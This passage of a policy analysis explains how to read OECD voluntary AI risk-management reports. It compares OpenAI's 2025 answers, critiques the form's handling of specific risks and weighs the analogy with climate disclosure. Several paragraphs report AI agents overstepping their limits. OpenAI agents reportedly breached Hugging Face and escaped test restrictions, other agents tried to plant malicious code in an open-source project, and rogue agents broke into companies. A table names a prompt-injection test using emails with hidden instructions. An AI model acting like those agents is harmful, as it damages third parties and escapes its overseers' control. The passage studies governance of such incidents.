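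For the 16 organisations that have filed twice, a reader can check last year's report for practices missing from the new one, and see whether the organisation explains why. It may have replaced a weak test with a better one, or dropped a promise that became inconvenient. Without a stated reason, an outside reader can't tell which. The new form could also be responsible, since a practice described in a paragraph in 2025 may now be recorded as a ticked box.

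Few people need to read a whole report with equal care. The best place to start depends on the reader's purpose.

| Reader | Where to start | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A customer choosing a supplier | 2.A, 10.A and 11.E | Release tests, treatment of the customer's data, and who handles which security duties |
| A journalist following up an incident | 2.B, 14.A and 23.A | What the company said it would do before the incident |
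| A researcher comparing companies | The tick lists in 2, 5.A and 12 | Practices that everyone chose from the same list |
| A company writing its own report | 7.A | How a similar organisation fits its practices together |

The six checks are most useful for finding the next question to ask. Turning them into a score would be a mistake, because a firm could do well on all six by describing a trivial practice in great detail. If a supplier's report names no decision-maker, the customer can email to ask who approved the current version. If the supplier can't answer within a few days, the customer has probably learned more from that than from the report.

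One example is the sentence the OECD quoted from a micro enterprise about checking what each AI tool can reach and do. Its scope is clear because it covers every tool, and it describes something the firm does now. It doesn't identify who assesses the tools, how many the firm has assessed, or whether anyone outside the firm has looked at the results. For a firm with fewer than ten employees, one follow-up question might settle most of this: "Which tool did you last reject, and why?"

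### OpenAI's reports and the Hugging Face breach

The opening question of version 1 asked how organisations classify risks, and a reader with five minutes would have learned more from OpenAI's first paragraph than from Anthropic's or Microsoft's. OpenAI summarised its Preparedness Framework, under which it tracks several categories of risk and records the levels of capability and remaining risk in a scorecard. Anthropic began by directing readers to another document, and Microsoft began with background on its commitment to the G7 and OECD's work.

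OpenAI's 2025 report is therefore good practice. OpenAI also filed on the new form in 2026, so a reader can use the earlier answers to list what to look for in the later ones.

| Check | What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What to look for in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Thresholds for all its models, but red-teaming details for GPT-4o | Which newer models the answers cover |
| In place or planned | Models rated "High" need added safeguards before release | A model that reached the level, and what OpenAI did |
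| Who decides | No named judge of whether safeguards are sufficient | A person or committee in 2.A |
| Numbers | More than 100 outside red teamers, with 45 languages between them | How many serious problems they found and how many OpenAI fixed |
| Outside review | Agreements with the American and British institutes | Which models the institutes tested, and whether they published results |
| Links | Pages on its bug bounty and on reporting model behaviour | Whether the pages still work and cover agents |

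OpenAI's 2025 answers are more detailed than most, but they mainly describe the work done, not what it found. A reader who learns that a hundred people red-teamed a model still doesn't know how many problems they found. A reader who wanted to judge whether GPT-4o was safe enough to release would have had to look for the findings in OpenAI's other publications.

Incidents are a harder test than the wording of an answer. In 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the voluntary investigation that followed produced concrete lessons, but its limited scope left important questions open. GovAI also describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

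The law did not guarantee a full public account either. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

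A public report could partly fill that gap, since a company can describe an incident in it whether or not any law requires this. But none of the OECD's questions on incidents calls for a list of them. Anyone reading OpenAI's 2026 report should therefore compare several answers with the breach:

- In 2.B, OpenAI should identify a particular change that it made because of the breach.
- In 3.D, it should describe the information it shares with others. The important point is whether a company that its agents have broken into would get the technical details, and how soon.
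- In question 8, it can tick restrictions on internet access during testing. That tick could be truthful even after an agent has escaped, because the restriction may cover only some test environments, or OpenAI may have added it afterwards.
- In 14.A, it can tick the controls it applies to agents. A reader should look for which of these failed.

If OpenAI left the breach out of all four answers, it did not necessarily break any of the OECD's rules, but it missed the most obvious chance to show that its process works.

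Readers should check dates before drawing conclusions from an omission. The OECD's list dates OpenAI's report to the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's to the second. Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October, after the OECD had published its report, so their absence from that report would prove very little. Timing would not explain their absence from Anthropic's next annual update.

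Readers can also hold later reports to a stricter standard. Hoefer describes how three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices in October for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training. A reader can ask whether a developer that files in January used these practices, which were not available to organisations in the first batch.

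The form doesn't require a list of incidents, so readers need to look elsewhere for them. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent cases through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached. The OECD's own AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a convenient place to start. A company with no incidents listed there may still have had some, especially if it is small and journalists seldom write about it.

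### Whether a report covers the risks that matter

The main criticism of the form's design is that a report could do well on all these checks and still leave out the company's most serious risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that reporting frameworks should ask companies which AI risks they face and which measures address them. Without both, outsiders can't judge whether a company is managing its most important risks. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), call the OECD's framework an "initial attempt" at standard reporting that remains "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

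The form's wording largely supports the criticism. In question 1, an organisation can tick that it keeps an internal list of risks, but it doesn't have to provide the list. In 1A, the OECD says that organisations "may also describe" situations in which their systems could pose an unreasonable risk, and how safeguards increase with a model's capabilities, so both descriptions are optional. The table in question 7 arranges practices by stage of development, so a reader sees what happens before deployment but not which danger each practice addresses.

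The legal research firm could therefore answer 1A truthfully by describing how its chief executive responds to serious errors, and never mention invented rulings.

The criticism is less fair to some other parts of the form. Questions 9, 10 and 11 cover copyright, privacy and cybersecurity, and each pairs a type of risk with a list of measures. The questions on agents and on labelling AI-generated content do much the same, and 7B covers fairness in data. But the OECD chose these subjects for every organisation that reports. No question requires an organisation to say that its main danger is fraud, or that it is a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

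Evidence suggests that large companies often leave such things out when the choice is theirs. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model helped search for relevant passages, and people reviewed its decisions. The researchers recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged, even if it described no response.

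Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the estimated share is 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions.

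These figures do not measure how well companies manage risks, because a company may deal with a risk it never mentions in public, or mention one and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out companies that were not listed on a stock market when the researchers drew it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the work and reviewed its design, although the researchers say it did not influence the data or the findings. Most of the 200 companies had never filled in the OECD's form, so the study can't show how they would answer it.

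Even so, the difference between 85% and 15% is relevant to question 1A. Developers were willing to discuss a familiar risk but were mostly silent about one that is harder to explain and more awkward to admit. Because question 1A invites examples, the answers will probably follow the same pattern.

The OECD could fix much of this with one short table. The legal research firm's version might have four rows:

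| Risk | Main measure | How the firm checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a ruling | A link to the original beside each citation | 200 test questions before each release |
| A summary reverses the outcome of a case | A separate test for appeals | A lawyer reads 50 answers a week |
| One client's searches reach another client | Separate storage for each client | Attempts to extract searches before each release |
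| A hostile email misdirects the agent | The agent cannot address or send email | 100 emails with hidden instructions |

A law firm could read this in a minute and notice what was missing. It might ask, for instance, what happens when the database lacks a recent ruling. Currently, the firm would have to gather the same information from the answers to 2.A, 7.A, 10.A and 14.A, and work out which test belonged to which risk.

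### How far the replies to the criticism hold

Defenders of the current form can reply that a voluntary questionnaire has to be easy to complete. Each extra question gives small firms another reason not to file, and readers would learn nothing from a detailed form that nobody completed.

This is a good argument against making every organisation report on all 24 of the MIT researchers' risks. It also counts to some extent against their own proposal, a standard set of risks plus others matched to each company's sector and role, because somebody would have to draw up and maintain those lists. The researchers have a good reason for wanting them, though. A hospital and a retailer might use the same image-recognition model, but the hospital could misdiagnose patients with darker skin while the retailer could lose money to fraudsters. Letting each organisation name its own three to five main risks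 would take less work, but it would also let a company leave out risks it would rather not discuss.

The argument is much weaker against the short table. Organisations that have answered the rest of the form properly already have the information to fill it in, and the OECD could make room by merging questions 5 and 25, which both concern standards. Large companies also have an interest in a form that is easy to complete and whose answers are hard to compare. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft took part in the OECD-led informal task force that developed version 2.0. There is no sign that Microsoft opposed a question on specific risks, but customers and civil society groups should have a say in how easy the form needs to be to complete.

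The reports may be useful to other companies even if outsiders can't verify them, because a firm can learn from a well-described test without knowing whether its competitor runs it every week. The OECD argues that the reports give companies concrete examples of how their peers put AI governance into practice, and the Tokyo interviews suggest that companies read one another's reports.

But this reply does more to support the MIT researchers' criticism than to rebut it. A firm that wants to copy a safeguard needs to know what risk it addresses and whether it worked. A statement such as "We use adversarial testing" provides neither piece of information. There is also little evidence yet that any company has changed its practices because of another company's report, which would be the real test of peer learning.

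The most ambitious reply is that climate reporting also began with voluntary and inconsistent disclosures, a comparison Saeri and colleagues make themselves. In 2017 an international task force on climate-related financial disclosures published recommendations that gave companies a common vocabulary. Researchers could then track what companies did, and regulators had something to standardise. The recommendations later became part of international sustainability standards, which some countries have made mandatory.

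The comparison is a reasonable defence of starting with a voluntary form. A government that wanted to require AI risk reports today would have few good examples of what to require, and the OECD's reports are beginning to supply them. The reports also add to what existing law requires, since the EU AI Act, as Saeri and colleagues point out, does not make companies report publicly on the AI risks they face or create.

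Voluntary emissions reporting may have made mandatory reporting possible, but its record is a poor defence of staying voluntary. The clearest change in behaviour cited came after the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

Climate reporting also had the advantage of a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every company's accounts, so investors can compare a steelmaker's emissions from one year to the next and with those of its rivals. No such unit exists for the risk that a chatbot leaks a customer's data or an agent breaks into another company's systems. AI reporting will have to use narrower measures, such as the number of invented court rulings in 200 answers, which are comparable only when companies state which risk they are measuring and how they tested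 for it.
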